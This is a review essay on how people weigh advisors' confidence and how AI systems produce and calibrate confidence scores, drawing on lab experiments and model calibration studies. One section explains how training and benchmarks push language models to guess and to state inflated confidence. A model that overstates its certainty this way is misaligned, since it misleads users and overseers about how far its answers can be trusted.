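In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung proposed that people learn how much to trust an advisor by noticing whether the advisor agrees with them when they are sure. Suppose a judge's confidence is calibrated. If the judge is 80% sure and the advisor disagrees, there is a 20% chance that the advisor is right. If the judge is only 55% sure, the chance is 45%, so the disagreement is much weaker evidence about the advisor.

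Agreement with an advisor is more informative when the judge is confident. Suppose a judge feels sure on half of the questions and gets 95% of those right, but is nearly guessing on the rest and gets 55% right. An advisor who is right 90% of the time will agree with the judge on 86% of the sure questions, while one who is right 65% of the time will agree on about 64%. On the unsure questions, the figures are 54% and 52%. Almost everything the judge can learn about the advisors from agreement therefore comes from questions the judge could have answered alone.

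A judge can also use the rule to learn that an advisor is more accurate than they are. Counting agreements can't reveal this, because even a perfect advisor agrees with the judge only as often as the judge is right.

In the first of three experiments, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and judged which contained more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each person was right about 71% of the time. After answering, participants heard one of four advisors say either "I'm sure" or "I think" it was on the left or the right, and then answered again. Half of the participants also heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. All four advisors said "I'm sure" half of the time, but they differed in how often they were right and in whether their confidence meant anything. For every ten answers, their records were:

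| Advisor | Sure and right | Sure and wrong | Unsure and right | Unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, informative confidence | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Accurate, uninformative confidence | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Inaccurate, informative confidence | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Inaccurate, uninformative confidence | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Over about 100 encounters with each advisor, people came to trust and follow accurate advisors more than inaccurate ones, and advisors whose confidence was informative more than those whose confidence was not. Feedback made no reliable difference to this pattern, although in the group without feedback the effect on trust ratings alone narrowly missed statistical significance. People could therefore learn something about an advisor's confidence without being told the right answers.

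Participants made less use of what they had learned about an advisor's confidence when deciding how far to trust a particular "I'm sure". They moved further toward the advice when the advisor was sure, and this accounted for about 12% of the variation in how much the advice influenced them. The size of this effect depended only slightly on whether the advisor's confidence was informative, which accounted for just 0.4% of the variation. Participants therefore gave extra weight to "I'm sure" even from advisors whose confidence was uninformative.

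They also seem to have missed how useful one of the inaccurate advisors was. A judge who knew the advisors' records could be right nine times out of ten by following the inaccurate advisor with informative confidence when that advisor was sure and choosing the other box when that advisor wasn't. A judge who relied on the accurate advisor with informative confidence could be right at most eight times out of ten. But people trusted the accurate advisors more, and nothing in their ratings suggests that they saw this inaccurate advisor as an exception.

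### When agreement misleads

Agreement is good evidence only if the judge and the advisor make their mistakes independently. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung created an advisor who was right only 60% of the time but agreed with the participant on 80% of trials. She agreed with five out of every six of the participant's wrong answers and a slightly smaller share of the right ones, so her agreement made it slightly more likely that the participant was wrong.

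Participants who received no feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisors who often agreed with them, but not to advisors who were more accurate. An advisor's accuracy and agreement both affected how these participants revised their answers, but agreement had the larger effect. Participants who received feedback trusted accurate advisors more, but when two advisors were equally accurate, they still put more trust in the one who agreed with them more often.

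In the third experiment, all of the advisors were right 70% of the time and agreed with participants equally often overall, but they differed in when they agreed. Without feedback, participants put most trust in the advisor who tended to agree when they felt sure, although the difference was reliable only in comparison with an advisor whose agreement didn't depend on the participant's confidence. With feedback, they trusted her less than an advisor who tended to agree with their right answers when they felt unsure. That advisor was more useful because she supported the right answers that participants were most likely to abandon.

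The researchers then simulated networks of agents who started with opposite biases and learned whom to trust. The agents came to trust others with the same bias when they seldom learned the right answers, but trusted both sides about equally when they often did.

### Seven advisors and an ideal judge

People who learn the right answer every time don't need to rely on agreement. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026), Joshua Zonca and colleagues studied how well such people use an advisor's confidence, analyzing data from 89 people in two experiments (46 and 43).

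On each trial, participants saw a cloud of about 55 dots for half a second, some moving in the same direction and the rest at random. They marked the common direction on a circle and rated from 0% to 100% how likely their answer was to be within 10 degrees of it. They then saw an advisor's direction and confidence beside their own, gave a final answer and learned the true direction. They earned more for accurate answers and for being more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

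Each participant met seven advisors, one at a time, for 54 trials each, and knew that the advisors were artificial. The researchers built the advisors from the participant's own record. One matched the participant in accuracy, average confidence and resolution. Of the others, one was 20 points more accurate than the participant, one was 20 points less accurate, one was 20 points more confident and one was 20 points less confident. The last two were as accurate and as confident as the participant, but one had high resolution and the other had none.

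To measure how well participants used the advice, the researchers compared their final answers with those of an ideal judge, a Bayesian model that works as follows:

1. When a new advisor appears, the model treats every level of accuracy, average confidence and resolution as equally likely.
2. On each trial, it takes the two directions and the two confidence ratings that the participant can also see.
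3. For each possible true direction, it calculates how likely those four reports would be, given what it has learned so far about the participant and the advisor.
4. It gives the most probable direction as its final answer. The position of this answer between the participant's and the advisor's gives the ideal weight of advice.
5. When the true direction appears, it updates its estimates of both people's traits and uses them on the next trial.

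The model has no information about a trial that the participant lacks. But it keeps a perfect record of past results, and it was trained on 7,680 simulated agents to capture how skill, difficulty and confidence usually go together. Its performance therefore shows the most that anyone could gain from the advice, and people could fall short of it without being careless.

### What people did with the advice

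In the first experiment, the advice raised participants' accuracy from 42% to 51% on average. The advisors were about as accurate as the participants overall, so the right average weight was about 0.5, but participants gave the advice a weight of 0.36. Even the advisor who was 20 points more accurate got an average weight below 0.5.

The table shows how many percentage points participants' final accuracy fell short of the ideal judge's:

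| Advisor compared with the participant | Shortfall, first experiment | Shortfall, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points more accurate | 12 | 10 |
| High resolution | 8 | 6 |
| Identical | 4 | 4 |
| 20 points less confident | 4 | Not reliable |
| 20 points more confident | Not reliable | Not reliable |
| 20 points less accurate | Not reliable | Not reliable |
| No resolution | Not reliable | Not reliable |

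Participants fell furthest short of the ideal judge when they had the best advisors. In the first experiment, they scored six points below the more accurate advisor, so they would have done better to copy its answers. Copying would still have wasted information, because the ideal judge scored about six points above that advisor.

Participants gave more weight to advisors who were more accurate than they were, and nearly as much extra weight to advisors who were more confident on average. The regression coefficients were 0.29 for the difference in accuracy and 0.28 for the difference in average confidence, so an advisor 20 points above the participant on either measure got about 0.06 more weight. The extra confidence carried no information about accuracy, because the researchers had added it to a copy of the participant. The ideal judge would have raised the weight by about 0.17 for the extra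 accuracy and by less than 0.03 for the extra confidence.

The ideal judge also responds slightly to average confidence, perhaps because it needs some trials to learn that an advisor exaggerates. People's mistake was to respond too strongly. The coefficients imply that people removed a little under half of the exaggeration from an advisor's stated confidence, while the ideal judge removed about four fifths. If an advisor says 80% where 60% would be justified, people treat it as roughly 71% and the ideal judge as roughly 64%.

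Participants also followed the advisor more on trials when it was surer than usual, but much less than they should have. They used their own confidence almost as well as the ideal judge, but their shortfall in using the advisor's confidence was about seven times as large. Egocentric discounting therefore applies to confidence as well as to opinions, because people believe their own certainty more readily than an advisor's.

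### Learning what an advisor is like and acting on it

Participants may have fallen short of the ideal judge because they learn slowly, and after dozens of trials still don't know how good an advisor is, or because they know and fail to act on it. If they learn slowly, their use of advice should still be changing late in each block, and telling them how good the advisor is should help a good deal. If they fail to act on what they know, their use of advice should settle early at the wrong level, and telling them should change little.

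Participants' use of advice settled by about the end of the first third of each block, after 18 trials. Their views of the advisors were also mostly sensible, which early settling alone doesn't guarantee. When they estimated the advisor's accuracy and their own after each block, they put the more accurate advisor about 10 points above themselves. This was half the true gap, but anyone who believes an advisor is better than they are should still give its advice more than half the weight. Participants gave it less than half.

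The second experiment tested this more directly. Before each block, participants saw their own and the advisor's accuracy and average confidence, along with a graph of how confident each had been when right and when wrong. The researchers taught participants to read the graph but not how to use it. Participants could now tell the advisors apart on every trait, yet they gave the advice an average weight of 0.35 and made the same errors as before. They came reliably closer to the ideal judge only in how far they followed the advisor when it was more confident than they were. The two experiments used different people, so the comparison is less clean than one with random assignment. But the information made no reliable difference to how closely people's weights matched the ideal, and the results leave room for only a small improvement.

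Resolution is a partial exception, because participants in the first experiment struggled to learn it. They estimated how confident each advisor was when right and when wrong. If an advisor's confidence typically varied by about 20 points, the high-resolution advisor would have been about 28 points more confident when right than when wrong, and the advisor with no resolution would have shown no gap. Participants' estimates of the gap differed by only about four points between the two advisors, and that difference could easily be chance.

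Participants rated the high-resolution advisor as about seven points more accurate than themselves, although it was no more accurate. They may have mistaken its ability to tell when it was right for skill at the task. They also followed an advisor's confidence slightly more closely when its resolution was better than their own, but adjusted only about a third as much as would have been ideal. In the second experiment, they could tell the two advisors apart but still adjusted too little.

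Participants in Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment did trust advisors with informative confidence more. They met each advisor about twice as often, and the advisors took turns within each block, which made comparing the advisors easier. An advisor who is always right when she says "I'm sure" is also easier to recognize than one whose percentages rise and fall with its accuracy. No study has varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters.

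Zonca and colleagues conclude that people struggle to turn general knowledge about an advisor into an adjustment on each trial. Suppose someone is 70% sure of their own answer, and an advisor they know to be overconfident by 20 points claims to be 85% sure. To compare the two, they have to correct both figures. Participants in the first experiment were 69% confident on average and right 46% of the time, so they were overconfident by 23 points. After both corrections, the advisor's answer is more likely to be right, at 65% to 47%, but someone who corrected only the advisor's figure would keep their own answer. In the second experiment, telling participants about their own overconfidence reduced it but didn't remove it.

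### Who makes good use of advice

People differed widely in how well they used the advice. Zonca and colleagues divided participants into thirds by how close their weights came to the ideal. The top third gained an average of 13 points in accuracy from the advice, and gained from the less accurate advisor too. The bottom third gained no more than two points from most advisors and lost four points with the less accurate one. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers used the same trials to form the groups and measure the gains.

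Participants whose own confidence had good resolution used advice better, and overconfident participants used it worse. The link with resolution remained after the researchers controlled for participants' accuracy. Participants who did poorly on the task also tended to be more overconfident and to have less informative confidence, so the people who most needed an advisor's help were the least likely to benefit from it. The researchers did not manipulate overconfidence, so the study can't show that training people to judge themselves better would improve their use of advice.

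### Learning from the advice itself

People can learn about the task from an advisor, as well as about the advisor. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, tested this with estimates of the distances between European capitals. In the first of three experiments, 189 students made ten estimates alone and then twenty more. For those twenty, some received an estimate from the same earlier participant each time, some from a different earlier participant each time, and some received no advice. The researchers looked at whether the students' first estimates, made before they saw the advice for that distance, became more accurate.

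Across the three experiments, people's first estimates improved after they had received advice on other distances, particularly when the advice was good. They could improve without knowing how accurate the advisor was. For example, someone who keeps finding their estimates higher than the advisor's can learn to lower the next one.

This kind of learning could make it harder to tell how good an advisor is. As judges adjust their estimates toward the advisor's, the two will agree more often, and a judge who never sees the true distances may take this agreement as evidence that the advisor is good. If the advisor's estimates are consistently too high, the judge may pick up the same error and trust the advisor more because of it. The experiment didn't test this. Its advisors also gave only estimates, so it can't show whether people also learn what an advisor's confidence is worth.

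### How far the dot tasks generalize

Most of this evidence comes from perceptual tasks in which people judge dots or striped patches in trials lasting a few seconds. These tasks let researchers control exactly how good the advisor is, but they also give participants advantages that people seldom have elsewhere. Zonca and colleagues' participants learned the true answer immediately after each trial, and their advisors' skill and habits stayed the same throughout a block. By contrast, a patient or an investor may get advice on a handful of different problems and learn the outcome of only some of them.

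In other ways, people may do better outside the laboratory. An advisor in a dot task can give an answer and a level of confidence but no reasons, so a judge has nothing else to assess. A mechanic who is 90% sure that the alternator has failed can explain what he tested, and the car's owner may be able to tell a careful explanation from a careless one. Zonca and colleagues also deliberately left out motives, reputation and social pressure, and their artificial advisors did not use ordinary language, as a chatbot would. Their results show that people can misuse an advisor's confidence even when they know what it is worth, but the size of the error could be quite different when people can question the advisor or have reason to doubt its honesty.

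## What an AI confidence score is and how it differs from a person's confidence

Zonca and colleagues made up the confidence of the artificial advisors in their dot tasks by altering each participant's own confidence. Real AI systems, by contrast, calculate their confidence scores, and they use different methods, so "87% confident" can mean different things in different systems.

### How a classifier produces a percentage

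A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, such as the possible faults in a car. Most are now neural networks, which learn from labeled examples. The network calculates a raw score for each category, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

probability of an option = exp(its score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all options

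T is the temperature, which is 1 unless the developers change it. Suppose a diagnostic program gives the alternator a score of 2 and the battery a score of 0. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the alternator gets 7.39 out of 8.39, or 88%. At a temperature of 2, the scores shrink to 1 and 0, and the alternator gets 2.72 out of 3.72, or 73%. The program ranks the alternator first either way, so its accuracy doesn't change.

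The formula does not ensure that the program is right 88% of the time when it shows 88%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that newer networks made fewer mistakes than older ones, but their probabilities were less trustworthy. It also found that adjusting the temperature was the simplest remedy and often the best. According to *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), developers run the network on a separate set of examples and choose the temperature that makes the correct answers most probable overall. If the program showed 88% for each of 1,000 cars but was right about only 730, they would choose a temperature of about 2.

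Adjusting the temperature improves calibration but has little effect on resolution. With two options, if the program gives one car a higher confidence score than another at a temperature of 1, it still gives that car the higher score at a temperature of 2.

### Three ways to get a score from a language model

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the softmax function to give every possible next token a probability. Developers can combine the probabilities of the tokens in an answer into one score. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean, so an answer made of two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 40% scores 60%. Multiplying the two would give 36%, and using only the first token would give 90%. *I-CALM* (2026) warns that such scores depend on the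 method of combining them, and that an answer's length and wording can distort them. The scores also measure how probable the words are rather than how probable the claim is. Asked when the Suez Canal opened, a model might divide its probability between "1869" and "in 1869", although both give the correct year.

A user can instead ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. The model writes this percentage the way it writes any other text, so it need not match the token probabilities. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes several ways to ask. The model can state one number for its answer, list two candidates with a probability for each, or divide 100% among all the candidates, including "None of the above". Dividing 100% makes the model compare the candidates, whereas a model that states a single number may consider only the answer it already favors. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency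 in LLMs* (2025) describes a hybrid method in which researchers ask the model to mark its answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong, then use the token probability of the "1" as the score.

Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often the most common answer appears. If seven of ten answers are 1869, the score is 70%. According to *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025), varied answers usually indicate uncertainty, but generating many answers takes more computing.

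Two examples in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) show when counting matching answers works and when it doesn't. A model asked three times for Kalai's birthday gave three different wrong dates. The agreement score would be only 33%, a useful warning. But when asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered 2 or 3 every time, and the right answer is 1. One of those answers must have appeared at least five times, so the score would be 50% or more.

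Scores can differ widely even for the same answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, calculated token scores in different contexts for answers that five small open models had given to questions from four datasets. The average score was 15% when the answer followed the question alone and 73% when it followed the full prompt that had produced it. Scores were usually below the model's accuracy in the first context and always above it in the second. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the choice of context decided whether the token score or the stated percentage looked better calibrated.

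### How well calibrated recent models are

Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and hit rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can get a perfect score by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer, as Ruth did with her 70%. A second measure, AUROC, measures resolution as the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so Ruth's would be 50% and Paul's 100%.

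Most of the recent figures are for the percentages models state, since companies often don't release token probabilities. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from the law school admission test, and most were underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages.

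People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It can arise even when people aren't trying to look good, because their confidence changes less with difficulty than their accuracy does. If an advisor's accuracy drops from 95% on an easy test to 55% on a hard one, while confidence drops only from 90% to 75%, the advisor will be underconfident on the easy test and overconfident on the hard one.

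To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues gave the models a person's sex and minimum age and asked them to guess the age at death. The models also stated how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the real probability came from American life tables. Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the other six were chat models. Both types guessed about equally well, with average chances of success of 54% and 53%, compared with 57% for the best possible guesses. But the reasoning models stated 54% confidence on average and the chat models 67%. When guesses had to be within one year, the average stated confidence for all models was 34%, and the real chance was about 10%.

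ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-choice questions. Some were unanswerable without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who guesses at random and says 25% each time gets an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

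Although Gemini and the volunteer had nearly the same score, the volunteer gained more from being able to tell doubtful answers from safe ones. Gemini was right 83% of the time and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had given their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, Gemini would have scored about 0.14 and the volunteer 0.21. But this is only one person, and a test that mixes arithmetic with unanswerable questions makes doubtful answers easy to spot.

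Models look much worse calibrated on very hard questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 academic questions, and the first models tested on it were less than 10% accurate, with calibration errors above 80 points. By August 2025, the best model was 25.3% accurate, with an error of 50 points. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) gives that accuracy figure for GPT-5. These errors are partly due to how Scale AI chose the questions. It accepted only ones that several leading models had failed, and any advisor looks overconfident on questions chosen because the advisor got them wrong.

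In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. They dropped 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. Its AUROC was 71%, so its percentages somewhat distinguished the conjectures it settled from those it didn't. They might have done so better if the list had included conjectures it considered hopeless.

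There is less evidence on the other two kinds of score, and it conflicts. In Kim and Kang's small models, the token score had an AUROC of 57% or 76%, depending on the context, and the stated percentage had an AUROC of 70%. They cite some earlier studies that favored stated percentages and others that favored token probabilities or agreement among repeated answers. Their results suggest that some of this conflict comes from how researchers took the measurements.

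### Scores that developers can check and correct

Developers can collect thousands of cases in which a program reported 87% confidence, but doing this for a mechanic's diagnoses is impractical. If an advisor is right 87% of the time at that confidence, the advisor's accuracy over ten cases will typically be within about 21 percentage points of 87%. Over 5,000 cases, it will typically be within about one point.

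Developers can also correct the score before anyone sees it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists several methods besides temperature scaling, including histogram binning, which replaces each score with the share of past answers in the same score range that were correct. If a program had Paul's record, histogram binning would change its 85% scores to 0%, because all the answers it gave at 85% were wrong. Participants in Zonca and colleagues' study did not make such corrections themselves, even when they knew the advisor's record. People who know that a score has been corrected should therefore follow it more closely than a person's stated confidence, and adjust more when it changes.

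A correction to confidence scores works well only if later cases resemble the ones used to make it. Michael and colleagues' models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, so lowering every score by nine points would correct the average overconfidence but worsen the underconfidence on easy tests. Users usually can't tell whether anyone has corrected the scores or what cases they used.

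### Nothing to lose by being wrong

A program doesn't lose clients or rank, or worry, when a confident answer turns out to be wrong, so the commitment account predicts that people will give less weight to 87% confidence from a program than from a person. The status account also predicts a weak effect, because a number doesn't convey a commanding manner. The signalling account makes no clear prediction, because the effect depends on whether users believe that the percentages reflect the program's evidence and that nobody has set up the program to sell them something.

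Low scores could also be easier to accept because a program has no career to damage. Van Zant's advisors exaggerated their confidence when they earned money by being hired, and patients in some studies thought less of a doctor who admitted doubt. Users may read a program's 55% as information about the problem instead of a sign of weakness.

But a lack of motives doesn't make a score accurate. Michael and colleagues considered whether machines might be better calibrated because they lack human motives, but found that their models were overconfident. Fear of being caught can also make people more careful. Kalai and colleagues note that someone who makes up people's birthdays will soon be embarrassed, while developers judge language models mainly by exams.

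### No voice or face

An AI confidence score has no hesitation or tone of voice. Among Pulford and colleagues' pairs, answering first may have signaled confidence, but a classifier usually takes as long on a doubtful case as on an obvious one. A score therefore lacks the cues that let a forceful person persuade without better evidence.

An AI confidence score is always an explicit claim, so it lacks the deniability that, according to Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, protects people who show overconfidence only in their manner. A wrong answer at 95% should therefore reduce trust in a program about as much as it would in a person who said "I'm 95% sure", and more than it would in a person who only looked certain.

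A chatbot can convey confidence through its wording as well as through a score. A fluent paragraph with no hedging sounds sure even if the score beneath it is 60%, and the reader has to decide which to believe. The precision of the score may also affect people. Few mechanics would say they were 87% sure, but listeners in Yaniv and Foster's studies preferred precise estimates, so "87%" might look more expert than "about 90%". But softmax can produce a score with any number of decimal places even when the score is badly calibrated.

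### What the percentage refers to

Suppose a program that diagnoses car faults shows "alternator, 87%". The car's owner might take this as the chance that this car's alternator has failed, as how often the program is right when it shows 87%, or as a sign of how far the alternator is ahead of the other possible faults.

If the program is calibrated, the hit rate across similar cars is a good estimate for this one, unless the owner has information the program lacks. An owner who replaced the alternator last week should assume a much lower probability and can reasonably ignore the program's 87%, even though that figure is still correct for similar cars in general.

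Reading the percentage as a lead over the other options is riskier, because it depends on how many options there are. If the alternator scores 2 and every other fault scores 0, softmax gives the alternator 88% with one other fault on the list, 79% with two and 45% with nine. An owner who sees 45% may conclude that the program is probably wrong and ignore it, even though the alternator is more than seven times as likely as any other fault. The percentages also add up to 100% even if the true fault isn't on the list.

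A language model's confidence score can also describe the wording of an answer or how often the model repeats that answer. People will therefore probably disagree about what an AI confidence score means, as Kent's colleagues disagreed about "serious possibility". The disagreement may be harder to notice with a number because everyone sees the same 87%.

### One system and many users

An overconfident mechanic misleads his own customers, and other mechanics exaggerate by different amounts, but a widely used AI program is miscalibrated in the same way for all its users. If it gives a million answers a day at 95% confidence and is right 80% of the time, 200,000 of those answers are wrong, rather than the 50,000 users would expect from its scores.

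Sharing a system also makes it harder for users to check one another. Suppose two people get the same answer to a two-choice question from independent advisors who are each right 80% of the time. If nothing else favors either answer, theirs is about 94% likely to be right. If they both got that answer from the same program, and it is also right 80% of the time, the answer is still only 80% likely to be right. People who compare answers without realizing they came from the same program are therefore likely to be too confident. Asking a chatbot again can help when its answers vary, as they did for Kalai's birthday, but not when it makes the same mistake every time.

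Because many people use the same chatbot, one widely reported confident mistake could also lower the trust of millions who never saw it make one, whereas a client who catches a consultant in a confident mistake learns only about that consultant. But developers who find the problem can correct the confidence score for all users at once.

### Why people may treat the score like a person's confidence anyway

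These differences would matter less if people responded to machines by habit. In experiments in the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people rated a computer more favorably when they gave the ratings on that computer than when they used a different one, as if out of politeness. Since few people believe computers have feelings, Nass argued that people apply social rules to machines without thinking. If so, they may apply the confidence heuristic in the same way. Zonca and colleagues' participants, for example, followed overconfident advisors too closely even though they knew the advisors were artificial.

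The companies that make AI systems have reputations, even if the systems don't. A company could lose customers if its system were often wrong when it reported 95% confidence, so users might treat the score as the company's commitment. But companies don't vouch for each answer. Michael and colleagues quote the notice ChatGPT shows users, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". With such a notice, a company can report high confidence without committing itself to the answer.

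### Training that favors confident answers

Companies' choices can also push models toward confidence, as the advice market pushed Moore's sellers. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers adjust the model to predict a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically why this tends to produce calibrated probabilities. If raising or lowering a whole group of the model's probabilities would fit the text better, training isn't finished. Calibrated models still make errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

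Developers then adjust the model further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate the model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the model to produce answers that the second program rates highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the second program picks up this preference. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's graphs showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* cites a study in which the percentages stated by models with this kind of training were more reliable than their token probabilities, so the training may damage one kind of score without damaging the other.

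The standard tests that companies use to compare models, called benchmarks, also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure.

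One proposal is to tell the model in each question how sure it should be before it answers, and to set the penalty for a wrong answer to match. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose nine, and "I don't know" would earn zero. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then lose three points on average by answering.

The argument explains guessing better than it explains inflated percentages. A benchmark that marks only the answer rewards a model for answering, but the model would get the same mark if it wrote "30% confident" beside the answer. Pressure to inflate the percentage seems more likely to come from raters who dislike hedging. Kalai and colleagues' paper is also mainly mathematical and doesn't measure how much of any model's overconfidence comes from benchmarks.

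### What laboratories have changed

OpenAI had begun to separate errors from admissions of ignorance before the paper appeared. SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions, counts questions that a model doesn't attempt separately from wrong answers (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*). OpenAI's post about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, compares two of its models on this test. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the post's figures.

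| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini (older) |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right when it answered | 46% | 24% |
| Points per 100 questions, errors free | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, each error costing one point | −4 | −51 |

The older model scores higher when only right answers count, although it is wrong three times as often as it is right. The newer model is much more selective about which questions it answers, but slightly more than half of its answers are still wrong.

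Anthropic also treats not guessing at low confidence as part of honesty, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card (the safety and testing report) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Progress hasn't been steady, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net accuracy score is slightly lower, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

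## Which findings hold for AI confidence scores

Companies can change how well a model's confidence scores match its accuracy, but users still have to decide what to do with the scores. The research on human advisors suggests six predictions about how they will respond:

1. They follow an AI system more when it reports higher confidence.
2. When they never learn the right answers, they go by its confidence instead of its accuracy.
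3. When they do learn the right answers, accuracy matters more to them than confidence.
4. A confident wrong answer costs the system more trust than a hesitant one.
5. The words "I'm not sure" lower its standing, but a probability or a range does not.
6. They give its advice less weight than it deserves because they favor their own view.

In the most informative experiments, researchers give everyone identical advice but tell some people that it came from a person and others that it came from a machine. Only the label differs, so it must cause any reliable difference between the groups.

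### Identical advice under two labels

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, compared how people respond to advice labeled as human or AI, in a project with over 1,100 online workers. In the main experiments, each participant answered 32 two-choice questions on one subject, such as the period of a painting or whether an online comment was sarcastic. They answered by placing a marker on a scale from "definitely" one answer to "definitely" the other, which also recorded their confidence. They then saw advice on the same scale, next to an icon of a person or a computer, and could move their marker.

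The advice came from the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, whichever icon appeared. Both groups read that the advisor was 80% accurate, and neither learned the right answers. The researchers counted the advice as used if the marker moved by at least 3.5% of the scale. They also ran the comparison with 37 dermatologists, who decided whether to biopsy skin lesions with advice from a real neural network.

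| Task | Participants | Source they expected to do better | Used "human" advice | Used "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | 147 | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| City in a photograph | 94 | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Sarcasm in online comments | 97 | Human | 39.8% | 34.0% |
| Income from census data | 98 | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% |
| Skin lesions | 37 dermatologists | – | 29.8% | 29.7% |

In the four tasks for the general public, people used advice about six percentage points more often when it was labeled as coming from the source they thought was better at the task. As a result, the same advice about paintings raised accuracy by 11.8 points when it was labeled as AI advice and by 7.1 points when it was labeled as human advice.

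Among people who switched to the other answer, the weight they gave the advice did not reliably differ between the two labels. The researchers therefore propose a two-step process like Himmelstein and Budescu's, in which the label affects only the first step, the decision whether to use the advice at all. Their test was strict, so it could have missed a small difference in weight.

Participants judged which source was better only after they had finished the task, so using the advice a lot might have led some of them to think it was good. But a smaller group who made this judgment both before and after the task showed no systematic change.

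The dermatologists used advice equally often under both labels, and their accuracy rose from about 68% to 74% either way. The sample was too small to rule out a difference of a few points between the labels. The researchers also point out that dermatologists normally get human advice from colleagues they know and trust, while the "human" in the experiment was a stranger.

Earlier label experiments had conflicting results. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which people moved less toward a forecast when it was labeled as coming from a statistical model than when it was labeled as coming from a human expert. Other studies have found that people prefer algorithms. Vodrahalli and colleagues' results suggest that the preference depends on the task, which may be one reason the earlier studies disagree.

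The preference may also depend on a person's experience with AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with help from a human or AI aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little experience tended to rely on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those with the most. A sample that mixes these groups could show no average preference even if most of its members had one.

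These experiments don't show whether "87% confident" influences people as much when it comes from a machine as when it comes from a person. Vodrahalli and colleagues estimated a single effect of the advisor's confidence for both labels combined, which could hide a difference between them. To test this, researchers would need to vary the label and the stated confidence separately, giving each participant the same answer from either a "person" or a "program", at either 95% or 55% confidence.

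### People follow higher scores more

Confident advice had more influence in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments. They estimated that if a participant had a 50% chance of using a piece of advice, a one-standard-deviation increase in the advice's confidence would raise that chance to about 55%, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the participant's confidence in their own answer would lower it to about 36%. Once people had decided to use the advice, its confidence made very little difference to how much they changed their answers. The effect of confidence on whether people used the advice also appeared among about 200 participants in Britain, about 200 in Asia, and the dermatologists.

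The advice for the general public was most confident on questions where earlier participants had agreed. People might have found those answers easier to accept even without noticing the confidence. The researchers accounted for differences between questions in their analysis and shifted half of the advice at random, but this probably doesn't rule out that explanation completely.

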